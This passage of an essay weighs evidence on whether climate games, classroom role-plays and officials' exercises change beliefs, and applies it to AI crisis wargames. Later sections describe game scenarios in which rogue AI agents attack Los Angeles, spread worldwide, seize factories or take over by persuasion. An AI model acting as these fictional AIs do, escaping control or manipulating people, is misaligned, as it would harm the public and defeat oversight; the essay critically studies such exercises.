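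Powerful people are evidently willing to play. UMass Lowell, where Rooney-Varga works, reports that 949 decision-makers took part in 37 En-ROADS sessions, including state representatives, foreign service officers and executives in energy and finance. About 32% of them, or roughly 300 people, completed surveys both before and after. That is a large number for this kind of audience, but any comparison leaves out two-thirds of the participants.

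Most of this research comes from a small group of researchers. Rooney-Varga led the 2018 and 2025 papers and the study of decision-makers, and Climate Interactive's *Peer Reviewed Research* lists her as first author of another paper on World Climate, from 2021. The results would be more convincing if someone with no connection to the models had replicated them with a control group.

### A negotiation over tipping points

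World Climate is about gradual warming, while AI crisis simulations are usually about something more abrupt that has never happened before. The closest climate equivalent is a tipping point, where a little extra warming sets off a large and possibly irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points* (van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a game can change how people see such a danger.

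They designed their game for diplomats, after earlier research had found that 61% of climate negotiators were unfamiliar with the concept. After a talk on the science, players represent countries from 2018 to 2043, in five rounds of five years each. In every round, they negotiate and divide a national budget among cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, developing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and climate finance for other countries. A computer model calculates the new temperature and the probability of passing each of five tipping points, then rolls digital dice to decide whether any of them happens. If one does, the countries it affects receive a card in each later round describing the damage and its cost.

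The coral reefs are already dying when the game begins. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of Arctic summer sea ice each start with a probability below 10%, while a shift in the northern forests and a change in the Indian monsoon each start at zero.

In the second part, players stop playing diplomats and form small groups to write stories set in 2118, in the world their decisions might have produced. Each group gets a place, a character and some facts about the local climate. A debrief follows.

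Between May 2018 and December 2019, 84 people played, mostly at UN climate talks and scientific conferences. Diplomats were hard to recruit and made up only 8% of players. Half of the players completed both surveys, and of these 42, about 24 were scientists and eight worked for non-governmental organisations.

Van Beek and colleagues expected players to become more concerned about tipping points and to see them as more serious, more likely, more personally relevant, and closer in place and time. The table shows the main results. On the timing questions, a lower number means people expected the effects sooner.

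| Question | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (1–5) | 4.46 | 4.62 | No significant change |
| Seriousness (1–5) | 4.50 | 4.55 | No significant change |
| Risk to the player's own life (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.61 | No significant change |
| Timing of coral reef effects (1–3) | 1.28 | 1.15 | No significant change |
| Timing of northern forest effects (1–3) | 1.55 | 1.87 | Later, the opposite of the prediction |
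| Likelihood of coral reef loss (1–7) | 5.50 | 6.41 | Higher, as predicted |
| Likelihood of Arctic ice loss (1–7) | 5.47 | 4.91 | Lower, the opposite of the prediction |

Tipping points also seemed no closer to players geographically after the game. Players still thought tipping points threatened other countries more than their own. Their expectations about the timing of the two ice-related tipping points did not change significantly either. The surveys did not support the predictions about concern and seriousness. The only significant change in perceived distance among all 42 players was the opposite of what was predicted. The prediction about likelihood held for the coral reefs but not for the Arctic.

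The share of players who thought the coral reef tipping point was virtually certain rose from 13% to 53%. But the opening talk alone could explain the increase, and the game then treated the loss of the reefs as a fact.

The game shifted players' beliefs about two tipping points in the wrong direction. The northern forests could not tip in the game, because the temperature never rose far enough by 2043, and players came away thinking the danger was further off. Arctic summer ice was at growing risk in every session, but players lost it to a dice roll in only three. Van Beek and colleagues think players may have rated its loss less likely because most of them had just seen the ice survive. They admit that when they designed the game, they had not considered that leaving a tipping point untriggered could make it seem more distant.

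This explanation is plausible but not firm. Comparing the sessions in which the ice disappeared with those in which it survived would test it well. Also, only 42 people answered the study's roughly ten questions, and the analysis did not include the kind of correction for multiple tests that Rooney-Varga and colleagues used. With that correction, the Arctic result would no longer be statistically significant.

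### When the survey and the debrief disagree

In the debriefs, players described a much stronger effect. Most of those who spoke said they were more concerned than before, and many said "much more concerned". Only two said they had already been very concerned and had not changed. Some talked about their own families and home towns, and one had begun to feel a little panic for their children. Several credited the stories about 2118, and one player said that "the concrete narratives force you to make it real".

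Van Beek and colleagues trusted the debriefs over the surveys, and concluded that the game had increased players' concern and made tipping points feel closer. They give three main reasons why the surveys didn't detect these changes: many players had started near the top of the scale, the sample was small, and some of the people who spoke in the debriefs were not among the 42 who had answered both surveys.

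The first reason works for only some of the questions. Before the game, 58% of players had already chosen the highest level of concern, so they could not report an increase. But the average rating for the risk to players' own lives was 3.51 out of 5, which left plenty of room for an increase, and it hardly changed. The debriefs had seemed to show some of the clearest effects on that question.

The small sample is a better explanation. With 42 people, a survey would miss a true change of 0.2 standard deviations about three times in four. The game could therefore have had a modest effect on almost everything the researchers measured, or no effect at all.

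The debriefs also had problems. Organisers asked a roomful of people, "Are you now more or less concerned about climate tipping points?", straight after several hours of work on the subject. Answering "less" would have been awkward, particularly in front of colleagues at a climate summit. Some players spoke often and others not at all, so nobody can tell how many agreed. Van Beek and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and also say they cannot make claims about cause and effect without a control group.

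The comments help explain how the game made a danger feel close to some players, but they can't show that it did so for the typical player. The survey is weak evidence on that question, but it is better than the comments because it gave everyone who answered it the same weight.

Van Beek and colleagues also cite a study of people who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which the climate collapses within days. Lowe and colleagues found in 2006 that viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought that abrupt change was less likely and further away. Imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely, but Lowe and colleagues thought the film had the opposite effect because viewers knew they were watching science fiction and stopped believing in the scenario.

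A survey that measured only concern would have made the film look like a success to anyone hoping to raise alarm. An AI simulation in which everything goes wrong in an afternoon could have the same mixed effect, leaving players more worried about AI in general but less inclined to believe in the particular disaster they acted out.

### Weaker results from other games

*ClimarisQ* (Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 review by Flood and colleagues of 46 studies of games about adapting to climate change. The review found overwhelmingly positive outcomes, such as trust between players and enthusiasm for learning. These are good reasons to run a game, but they are not beliefs about the danger of climate change. Combining the studies also doesn't remove biases that many of them may share, for example from having no control group or relying on volunteers. Van Beek and colleagues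 add that most climate games are for students or the general public, so there is especially little research on policy audiences.

Faranda and colleagues also mention work by Meya and Eisenack on the board game Keep Cool, and say the game is linked to shifts in students' sense of responsibility and optimism about cooperation. These are beliefs about people and politics, which players experience directly when they negotiate. An hour or two of bargaining seems less likely to change their views on the physics of climate change.

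The evaluation of ClimarisQ found modest effects. In this computer game, the player is a politician who accepts or rejects advisers' proposals while trying to keep the environment, the budget and their own popularity above zero. Of the 77 users who answered a questionnaire, most said the game had not substantially changed their everyday lives, and many said they had learned no new facts. Some came away with a better appreciation of how hard it is to balance the three goals. The respondents were volunteers, mostly well educated and familiar with the subject, and they answered the questionnaire only after playing. Faranda and colleagues, who also designed the game, say they measured what people thought they had learned, not what they had actually learned.

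Climate Fresk, a collaborative card game with no roles or negotiation, has reached more than two million people, according to UWE Bristol's *How to stop worrying and love climate action with Climate Fresk*. Over three hours, players arrange cards showing the causes and effects of climate change in the right order, then talk about their feelings and what they could do. Giorgio Graffino and Margarida Sardo observed two public workshops and interviewed a few participants a week later. The participants, who had all been well informed about climate change beforehand, said they knew more and could see the larger picture better. But they also said the game had reinforced what they already believed about solutions, and that they felt no more able to do anything about the problem.

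Graffino and Sardo then surveyed 38 of the game's British facilitators. About 90% said that belonging to the community of facilitators had inspired them to act, for instance by switching banks or getting involved in politics. People who volunteer to run climate workshops aren't typical, and we can't tell from the survey what they would have done otherwise. But running workshops repeatedly, among friends who also run them, takes much more commitment than attending one, and it may well change people more. Something similar could be true of the facilitators of Intelligence Rising.

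Few of these studies have a comparison group. An exception is *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, in which people in the United Kingdom played either a choose-your-own-story game about a future shaped by climate change or a placebo game. Of those who played the climate game, 72% said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49% of the placebo group. The climate players also felt more empathy, sadness, anxiety, guilt and helplessness, and less indifference. Because both groups played a game, the novelty of playing is unlikely to explain these differences. The study is good evidence that a climate story can stir up strong feelings, including some, such as helplessness, that few organisers would want to cause.

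### Would AI games have the same effects?

The strongest objection to using climate results as a guide to AI games is that the two kinds of game decide outcomes differently. In the climate games, a model called C-ROADS calculates the temperature that results from players' pledges. It closely reproduces historical climate data from 1850 onwards and matches the projections of much larger climate models up to 2100. Players who doubt its assumptions can change them, for example by making the climate less sensitive to carbon dioxide, and compare the results. Two groups that make the same pledges under the same assumptions get the same temperature, whoever runs the session.

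AI games have nothing comparable. Intelligence Rising has a fixed technology tree, but its facilitator still has to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or how a public reacts. Those rulings may be sensible, but there is no historical record of escaped AI systems to check them against. Different facilitators could rule differently on the same move, as could the same facilitator on different days.

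This matters most for what players learn about the danger itself. The bathtub problem has a correct solution, so the researchers could tell that players understood the atmosphere better after the game. The organiser of an AI game can test players on who makes advanced chips or what a government's legal powers are, but not on how quickly a loss of control would unfold. Players who leave World Climate more worried have probably moved closer to the view of most climate scientists. An AI game that worries its players moves them closer to the scenario writer's view, while AI experts disagree widely.

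But something other than the model may change people's feelings. Everyone in the World Climate study had both the role-play and C-ROADS, so the study can't separate their effects. Van Beek and colleagues gave most of the credit to the storytelling, which used the results of the negotiation but had no model of its own. The placebo experiment also used a story. If drama and personal detail cause most of the change, AI games should be able to raise concern about as much as climate games do. The World Climate figures suggest a modest increase of perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, before any allowance for demand effects. But a game with a badly mistaken scenario could then raise concern just as much as one with a good scenario.

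C-ROADS calculates the temperature that would follow from a set of pledges, but the players choose the pledges, and nothing in the model shows whether the real China would accept a given deal. Students who leave World Climate thinking that countries can cooperate, or that they never will, are generalising from the behaviour of other students. AI games have the same weakness, because many of the beliefs their organisers care about also concern how others would behave, such as whether companies would agree to a pause or whether a rival would cheat. The climate evidence is a fairly good guide to how games affect these beliefs, since in both cases players learn from watching people negotiate rather than from physics.

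AI games could be less persuasive than climate role-plays, especially to sceptics. Someone who doubts a climate model can ask the facilitator to change a number and run it again, but someone who doubts a ruling in an AI game can only argue about it or stop taking the game seriously, as viewers of the disaster film seem to have done. AI games could also change beliefs more, because most people have heard about climate change for years and know what they think, while fewer have settled views on how an AI emergency would unfold. The experiments with personalised stories found larger changes in attitudes to satellite attacks than to the more familiar subject of science funding.

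The Arctic ice result may be the most practical warning for anyone who runs AI games. If players did lower their estimate because of lucky dice rolls, good luck in an AI game could also leave players with a false sense of safety. An organiser could check for this by comparing the answers of lucky and unlucky groups.

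## What do classroom simulations and officials' exercises show?

Lecturers in politics and international relations have run role-plays for decades. Students play ministers or UN delegates and bargain under voting rules. Usually no scientific model calculates the consequences of their deal, and in that respect these games resemble Intelligence Rising more than World Climate does. But students don't have a department to answer to or a public position to defend, so studies of working officials deserve extra attention, even when they are small.

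### Simulations against ordinary teaching

In *Looking at role-play simulations of political decision-making in higher education*, Duchatelet, Gijbels and colleagues (2019) reviewed 36 studies of university games with 12 to 300 players and called the findings on the games' benefits inconclusive. Even in the most recent decade they covered, over a third of the studies relied entirely on material from the course itself, such as exam grades, reflection papers and student feedback. About a third of the studies either reported benefits that the lecturers had not listed among their aims, or listed aims and never checked whether they were met. Reporting unlisted benefits makes a positive finding more likely, because lecturers can choose which benefit to report after seeing the results.

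Studies comparing simulations with other teaching have had mixed results. Raymond and Usherwood (2013) describe several in *Assessment in Simulations*. Frederking and Baranowski each found that students of American government scored higher on exams if they had taken part in a simulation. Krain and Lantis found that students learned from a diplomacy simulation, but also from lectures and discussion, though possibly in different ways. Powner and Allendoerfer found that students did better on multiple-choice questions after a short role-play than after a class discussion, but their overall performance did not differ significantly. Stroessner and colleagues found that a series of role-playing exercises did not significantly improve first-year students' writing and improved their speaking only marginally.

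Chad Raymond, an American political scientist, also had disappointing results in his own courses. In *Outsourcing Learning* (2015), Raymond recalls a Middle East crisis simulation he ran in 2006. It took a lot of time and effort, and the players' exam scores were not significantly better than those of students who had ordinary lectures and assignments. He then designed a game about Europe in 1914. The students who played it in 2009 scored no higher than the 2008 class, which had played no game. The 2011 players did better than the 2009 players but still averaged below the 2008 class.

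The games may still have taught students something extra that these results don't show. Raymond's classes had between 13 and 34 students. With 25 students in each of two groups, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large benefit for any teaching method, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Raymond also dropped one of the three exams when he introduced the 1914 game, so the classes did not take quite the same course.

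A larger comparison favours simulations. *Disentangling Perception and Performance* followed 244 students on an introductory international relations course over three years. Classes that played simulations did better on weekly quizzes and the final exam than classes that held debates and discussions, and both strong and weak students benefited. Debates are a demanding comparison because they also require students to take part. But the researchers assigned whole classes to each method, and students in the same class share a timetable and classmates, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than 244 suggests.

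Simulations therefore probably teach facts and concepts at least as well as ordinary classes, and sometimes better. It is less clear whether students learn them from playing. Duchatelet and colleagues found that studies reporting gains in knowledge almost always included preparatory meetings, which often involved sharing information. Students may have learned the material in those meetings, just as players of an AI game may learn from the opening slides.

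None of the 36 studies tested whether a simulation's structure, such as its length or how much the teacher intervened, affected what students learned. An organiser therefore cannot use them to choose between a 90-minute AI exercise and a four-hour one.

### Students who felt they had learned

In 2012 Raymond switched to Statecraft, a commercial online game in which teams run fictional countries. Students' average agreement with "I learned a great deal in this course" was 13 or 14% higher than in the 2008 class, which had no game. Ratings were 20 to 40% higher on three other questions, including whether the teaching had helped them learn and whether the course materials were useful. Average final grades hardly changed.

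Raymond argues that student ratings may be as good a guide to learning as grades, because American universities give so many high marks. He is right that grades between B and B+ leave little room to show a difference. But only 13 students filled in the 2008 evaluation, and he had since replaced one of the course books, which could easily affect whether students found the materials useful. His 2006 simulation is also a reason for caution, because students called it a useful educational experience, but their exam scores did not improve and they rated his teaching lower.

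In *EduSOC*, Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and knowledge separately in a cybersecurity exercise. Students played analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. For about 90 minutes, small groups investigated a stream of real and false alerts. They could question AI characters representing other departments, which pointed them towards evidence without giving away the answer. The groups then decided which incidents to escalate.

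Before and after the exercise, students answered the same ten multiple-choice questions about handling alerts and rated their own ability to investigate and prioritise them. The researchers matched the before and after answers of 50 students.

| Group | Students | Test score out of 10 | Confidence, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18 to 7.27 | 3.02 to 3.64 |
| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60 to 6.90 | 3.14 to 3.51 |
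| Information security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00 to 7.95 | 3.29 to 3.56 |

Confidence rose significantly in all three groups, but test scores rose significantly only among the postgraduates. The management students gained the most confidence and the least knowledge. With so few students, the differences in confidence between the groups could be due to chance. Still, an organiser who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the exercise worked for everyone.

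The postgraduates' improvement is hard to interpret. Higgins and colleagues suggest that their specialist background helped them benefit, yet they had the lowest scores on the first test. There was no comparison group, so practice on the same questions could explain part of the gain, though the undergraduates had the same practice and barely improved. The students took the second test soon after playing and were not tested again.

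People are also bad at judging how an experience has affected them. Raymond and Usherwood point out that a player's opinion of a simulation may depend on whether it confirmed what the player already believed. Someone who arrives convinced that companies will race to build dangerous AI, and then sees this happen in a game, may praise the session as eye-opening even though it did not change her views. They also cite a study by Steck, Buonnano and Eagles in which students from the same school tended to share the same opinion of a simulation. Colleagues from one think tank could easily share an opinion in a debrief too.

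### Less evidence about attitudes

Half of the studies that Duchatelet and colleagues reviewed reported only on knowledge and skills. Far fewer covered motivation, confidence or "political efficacy", the feeling that one can influence politics. Even these outcomes mostly concern how participants feel about themselves or the subject, not how likely or serious they think a danger is.

Clark and Scherpereel, in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, used a better design than most. They surveyed students before and after a simulation of European Union decision-making, and gave the same surveys to students who did not take part. They conclude that simulations can increase knowledge and engagement and may help with public speaking and leadership, but that the effect on empathy depends on other conditions. Because players argue for someone else's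 country, an organiser may reasonably hope that the American and Chinese teams in an AI game will leave with more sympathy for each other, but should test whether they do.

The classroom research gives some reason to expect that players in AI exercises will remember who regulates what or how a negotiation works. It offers very little evidence about whether they will leave more worried about AI or with a different estimate of the risk.

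### When the players are officials

Haug, Huitema and Wenzler (2011), in *Learning through games?*, evaluated an exercise with policymakers and experts on how European countries should share the burden of future climate policy. They looked for three kinds of learning: cognitive (what participants knew or understood), relational (how they saw and dealt with one another) and normative (what they valued or thought policy should achieve). They found limited evidence of learning, most of it cognitive or relational.

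One exercise can't establish that games don't change officials' goals, but the result is what one would expect of people who arrive with commitments. A student can quickly decide that poorer countries deserve a more generous deal, while a civil servant may have spent years defending her government's position and will have to keep defending it after the exercise. She may also change her mind and not admit it on a form that a colleague might see. Officials could therefore have good professional reasons to report too little change, whereas the usual worry with students is that they report too much to please the teacher.

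Haug and colleagues reduced this problem in an unusual way, by having participants draw concept maps before and after the exercise. These diagrams show how a person connects the ideas in a subject, so researchers can compare the two maps to look for a change in someone's thinking without asking her whether she has learned anything. In an AI exercise, an official might first connect "escaped model" only to "the company that built it", and afterwards add the cloud provider, the electricity supplier and a foreign government. The new map would show that she was thinking about more of the problem, but not that she was right about it.

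Alejandro, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Role-Play Simulations for Decision Making in Contexts of Uncertainty*, explain how hard it is to run any game with senior people. In November 2021, they brought 12 politicians and 12 scientists to the University of Lausanne for half a day and had them swap roles. The scientists played politicians deciding whether to authorise a pilot project for capturing carbon, and the politicians played scientists writing a grant proposal. Seven organisers and a project manager spent a year preparing. The team gave out questionnaires before and after the game, but the article reports no results on learning.

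Several of their solutions would make an evaluation harder. They recommend recruiting through personal networks and securing a prominent participant early to attract others. Personal networks also let organisers ask about a candidate's behaviour and leave out anyone likely to be disrespectful. This makes sense if the aim is a productive session, but it could easily remove the people most hostile to the exercise, whose reactions would be the most informative. The researchers also warn that strong antagonism between science and politics can jeopardise a simulation from the start. An AI exercise could run into similar trouble with officials who think its premise is far-fetched.

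Status causes problems during play as well. Alejandro and colleagues note that policymakers and experts are used to being listened to, may challenge the facilitator and tend to talk for too long. Some people turn their characters into caricatures, and others worry about what their group will produce. A minister who performs badly in front of colleagues may remember the embarrassment better than the lesson, so the facilitator may need to correct a struggling participant privately, with a note or a quiet word.

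Even if all 24 participants in an exercise like the one in Lausanne answered both surveys, the average change would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than any of the average changes among World Climate players. Busy people also skip surveys, and confidentiality may rule out reporting answers by job or department. An evaluation that finds no significant change among senior officials will often be too small to tell a modest effect from none.

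### From a lesson to a changed plan

Exercises can be useful to organisations even if they don't change anyone's general beliefs. Suppose an agency rehearses the shutdown of a data centre, and its duty officer finds that the operator's emergency number no longer works. One failed call is enough to establish the problem, whereas the agency would need a control group and a large sample to show that the exercise had changed people's attitudes. A small exercise can therefore provide better evidence about procedures than about beliefs, provided that players use their real plans and powers. If they are improvising in invented roles, a plan may seem to be missing only because the player has never heard of it.

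But if the duty officer moves to another job before anyone corrects the plan, the agency may lose the lesson completely. A policy can also change even though few people have learned anything.

*Does learning matter for policy outcomes?* (2017) examines such a case, which did not involve a simulation. The European Union decided to devote 20% of its 2014–2020 budget to climate action. Over the previous decade, the belief that climate goals belonged in other policies, such as the budget, had developed mainly among a few European Commission officials working on climate. They pushed the policy through largely because of convictions they already held. There is little evidence that learning mattered much in the other European institutions.

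An AI exercise held before a decision like that could have looked influential, even though the officials had made up their minds years earlier. They would have attended, praised it and then changed the budget. Conversely, a game could teach thirty junior staff a great deal without affecting policy, because none of them has control over it.

To test whether an exercise improved preparedness, organisers could give participants a practical task, such as finding out within ten minutes who can legally order a shutdown, and repeat it some months later. They could also compare the old and new versions of the emergency plan. The most informative check would be to give the new plan to staff who missed the exercise and see whether they could carry it out.

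## Do the exercises build in their conclusions?

The criticism is that organisers assume dangerous AI will arrive soon, players spend an afternoon acting on that assumption, and they go home treating it as something the game showed them. A player who comes away expecting AI systems to escape human control may have learned only what the scenario's author expects. Participants can still learn something true from a far-fetched scenario, such as when an agency dials an emergency number during the exercise and finds that it is dead.

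An exercise can reasonably rest on assumptions. A fire drill assumes a fire, but participants don't conclude that fires have become more common, because they already know roughly how often buildings burn. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control of AI. Someone new to the subject may know little about it beyond what the game shows, so they have a greater need to know which parts the organisers decided in advance.

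### Where the assumptions come in

Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise based on the *AI 2027* forecast. AI abilities grow at the pace set by the forecast, and a facilitator from the team that wrote it guides the session. Players can decide how governments respond to superhuman AI, but they can't discover that it takes until 2040 to arrive. The fixed pace suits the aim Adler describes, which is to understand rapid AI development "if it does happen", but it also means that no session can test the forecast.

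The same organisers set the AI's goals partly by rolling dice. Depending on the roll, the AI may share human values, have goals that conflict with them, or have some mixture. This is fairer than scripting the AI to be hostile every time, since some sessions start with a well-behaved AI, but the designers still choose the odds. If four faces of a six-sided die stood for a misaligned AI, about two-thirds of sessions would start with one, and that fraction would reflect only the designers' opinion.

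Dice may be a poor way to set the AI's goals. The Strategy Bridge's *Wargaming Unpredictable Adversaries and Unreliable Allies* recommends random events only for actors whose behaviour is secondary to the outcome, and more careful modelling for those who matter more. In a game about AI takeover, hardly anything matters more than the AI's goals. It helps that a person plays the AI once the dice have set its goals, but one roll can still strongly affect how the game ends.

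The facilitator also has to decide which moves work. One player who has taken part in two of the team's exercises reported that an AI could take over the world by persuasion fairly early in the game, once every important person had AI advisers, but wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive. A facilitator who rules that persuasion usually works has settled one of the main questions about how dangerous AI is, and the players may not notice.

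*Designing Tomorrow's Wargame* gives an older example, the computer game Balance of Power. The player ran a superpower during the Cold War, and the designer had left no way to win by putting heavy pressure on the Soviet Union. The essay objects that Ronald Reagan won in just that way. Historians disagree about how much Reagan's policies contributed to the Soviet collapse, but either way, the designer had decided in advance that confrontation would fail. A player who tried it fifty times and lost every time would have learned only the designer's opinion of it.

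The choice of players can also shape the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns that recurred in Intelligence Rising, including that American elections disrupt long-term strategy, that a transfer of power to the right can harm AI policy, and that China is generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk. This could be true of the real countries, but about half of the games took place in the United Kingdom, many players were students or effective altruists, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Players who find a Republican president hard to portray may well play him as a caricature.

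Finally, the facilitator chooses what to ask in the debrief. Participants will list preventive measures if asked "What could we do now to prevent this?" and flaws in the scenario if asked "Which part of this could not happen?" Either question is reasonable, but a group that hears only the first will spend its last half-hour assuming the disaster needs preventing.

### The same game with a different government in charge

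Changing one premise can reverse the ending. The player who doubted the AI's powers of persuasion had earlier tried a version similar to a scenario called Plan A. In that scenario, the US government is more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. Humans won easily. In the next version, called "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

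The player attributed this to China having less computing power and less influence abroad, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't share China's fears. In the Plan A game, the United States had proposed the deal, and even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing it to back a Chinese counterproposal. "Optimal China" also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. At least one other person thought China could have played more aggressively.

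The designers chose which government would be sensible, so neither ending is evidence about how likely an AI takeover is. Together, they suggest that it may matter a great deal which country wants the pause, but that conclusion rests on one session of each version, and the AI's goals may have differed too. The argument about leverage is more useful than the score because a China specialist who has never seen the game can judge whether it is right.

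RAND had a similar, unplanned experience in the 1950s. Its mathematicians and social scientists built the first political-military simulations, called the Cold War Games, to understand how nuclear weapons would affect war and international politics. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. A general who saw only one division's game could have confidently drawn the opposite lesson about nuclear war from a general who saw only the other's.

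### An attack on Los Angeles

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants, playing the president's senior advisers, discuss how to respond. In the second turn, set a week later, RAND tells them that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why. RAND wrote this turn in advance, so participants receive it whatever they recommended in the first.

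The researchers say they "chose to lean into" the risk of loss of control because people often describe it as potentially very large, although it is unclear what form it might take. The exercise is therefore not evidence that AI agents will behave as they do in the scenario.

Some of the participants' conclusions also depend on the scenario's premise. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent because the agents in the scenario had already spread so far. They might have been much more hopeful if RAND had written a version in which the agents had reached only three data centres.

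Other conclusions are more robust. Because RAND didn't reveal the attacker in the first turn, participants in every run had to argue about who it was, and they saw that the possible responses were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could lose the partner it needed. This would matter even if rogue AI agents never appear, because terrorists could cause the same confusion.

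Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, and they doubted that the government could do it. The exercise's design may have encouraged the idea of a shutdown. Participants discussed courses of action that the organisers had written and presented as the work of the advisers' staffs, and in RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. The idea's appearance in all four runs is therefore not very surprising. Whether the government has the means to carry out a selective shutdown is a separate question that can be checked.

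According to RAND's table of participants, 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, but the mix varied widely between runs. One run had eleven current or former government officials and no analysts, while another had eleven analysts and one official. To find officials, the team started with offices that dealt with AI policy or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by invitees and RAND's own AI experts. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably also favours people who already think a two-hour exercise on such a scenario is worthwhile.

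### Eight disasters in ten runs

A game can end dramatically without giving anyone a reason to change their estimate of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the real danger of losing control of AI is high and a 70% chance that it is low. She watches ten runs of a game, and eight end in disaster.

Her conclusion should depend on how often the game would have ended in disaster if the real danger were low. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she should multiply her original odds that the danger is high by a ratio: the chance of seeing this result if the danger is high, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is low.

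Suppose the designers chose the AI's abilities, the dice and the rulings so that about 8 runs in 10 end in disaster either way. The ratio for a disastrous run is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, so her odds stay at 30 to 70. A run that ends well doesn't change them either, because 0.2 divided by 0.2 is also 1. Even after a hundred runs, she would have no reason to move from 30%.

A game whose results depended on the real danger would give her evidence about it. If 8 runs in 10 ended in disaster when the danger was high but only 4 in 10 when it was low, one disastrous run would double her odds, raising her probability from 30% to about 46%. One run that ended well would lower it from 30% to about 13%.

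It is hard to see how an AI game could work like that, at least for its central premises. The dice roll the same way whether or not AI is dangerous. Information about the real world has to come from something connected to it, such as a player who knows what her agency can do. The premises do show what the designers believe, and if the designers are well informed, their opinion is some evidence. But the official could have asked them for it directly, and she should count it only once, however many runs she watches.

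The same ten runs could also teach the official something that doesn't depend on the odds the designers chose. Suppose that in every run, including the two that ended well, the player in charge of homeland security tries to order a data centre to disconnect, and a government lawyer at the table points out that no law gives him that power. She can check this with her own lawyers, and if they agree, one run would have been enough to show her the problem.

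Learning about the missing power can then justify changing her estimate of a catastrophe. Suppose she had put the chance of a dangerous AI escaping within ten years at 10%, and the chance that the government would fail to contain it if it did at 50%, for a 5% chance of an uncontained escape. She now raises the chance of failure to 70%, which brings the total to 7%. She keeps the 10% because the game gave her no evidence about how likely an escape is. If Congress later fills the gap in the law, she should lower the total again.

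### Levine's objection and Schelling's reply

Researchers at RAND had much of this argument in 1964. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones sent drafts about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games through internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant a generation later and republished the drafts as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). He had played crisis games himself, according to a RAND memorandum on the method.

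Levine worried that playing a plausible scenario would make it seem probable, because it would become more real to the players than the possibilities they had not explored. Carroll's experiment on imagining election results later gave this some support. Levine also complained of "ersatz history" (scenarios that depart a long way from present events) and "ersatz people" (players who are unlike the leaders they represent). He thought these biases made games a poor source even of ideas to test. He also expected people to use the results as evidence when they had no such value, especially if the write-up sounded like a policy conclusion.

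Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended games by pointing to what happens between teams. He defined a game as having at least two separate groups that make decisions without knowing each other's plans. They can misread each other's threats or miss a concession, which one analyst, or a team that works together, cannot reproduce. He compared this to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it already knows where the face is, so he has to show the picture to someone else to learn how hard the face is to find.

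He later restated the point in a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. A person, however rigorous, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In the same essay he conceded that the other attractions of games, such as holding people's attention, are no reason to think ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights.

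Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that a game start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, since quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He admitted that this was imperfect but could think of worse methods, such as refighting the last war. RAND's AI scenarios do much the same, taking place 12 to 18 months ahead with politics and technical weaknesses much like today's. But this approach is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whereas planners in 1964 knew roughly what a missile could do.

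Levine and Schelling were partly answering different questions. Schelling showed that games can reveal possibilities nobody had considered, which is a good reason to play them. Levine's strongest point was that finding a possibility doesn't show how likely it is, and Schelling's reply doesn't contradict that.

Schelling's defence also doesn't cover every exercise. It covers Intelligence Rising, in which rival teams take secret actions. In Robot Insurgency, the members of a single committee sit around one table and hear the same briefing. That isn't a game by Schelling's definition, so organisers of that kind of exercise need a different argument for it.

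Schelling's own research drew similar criticism. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* asks why anyone should believe his experiments rather than those of Deutsch, another researcher, who reached opposite conclusions and thought lasting understandings between the Cold War rivals might be unlikely.

### Organisers who want a law passed

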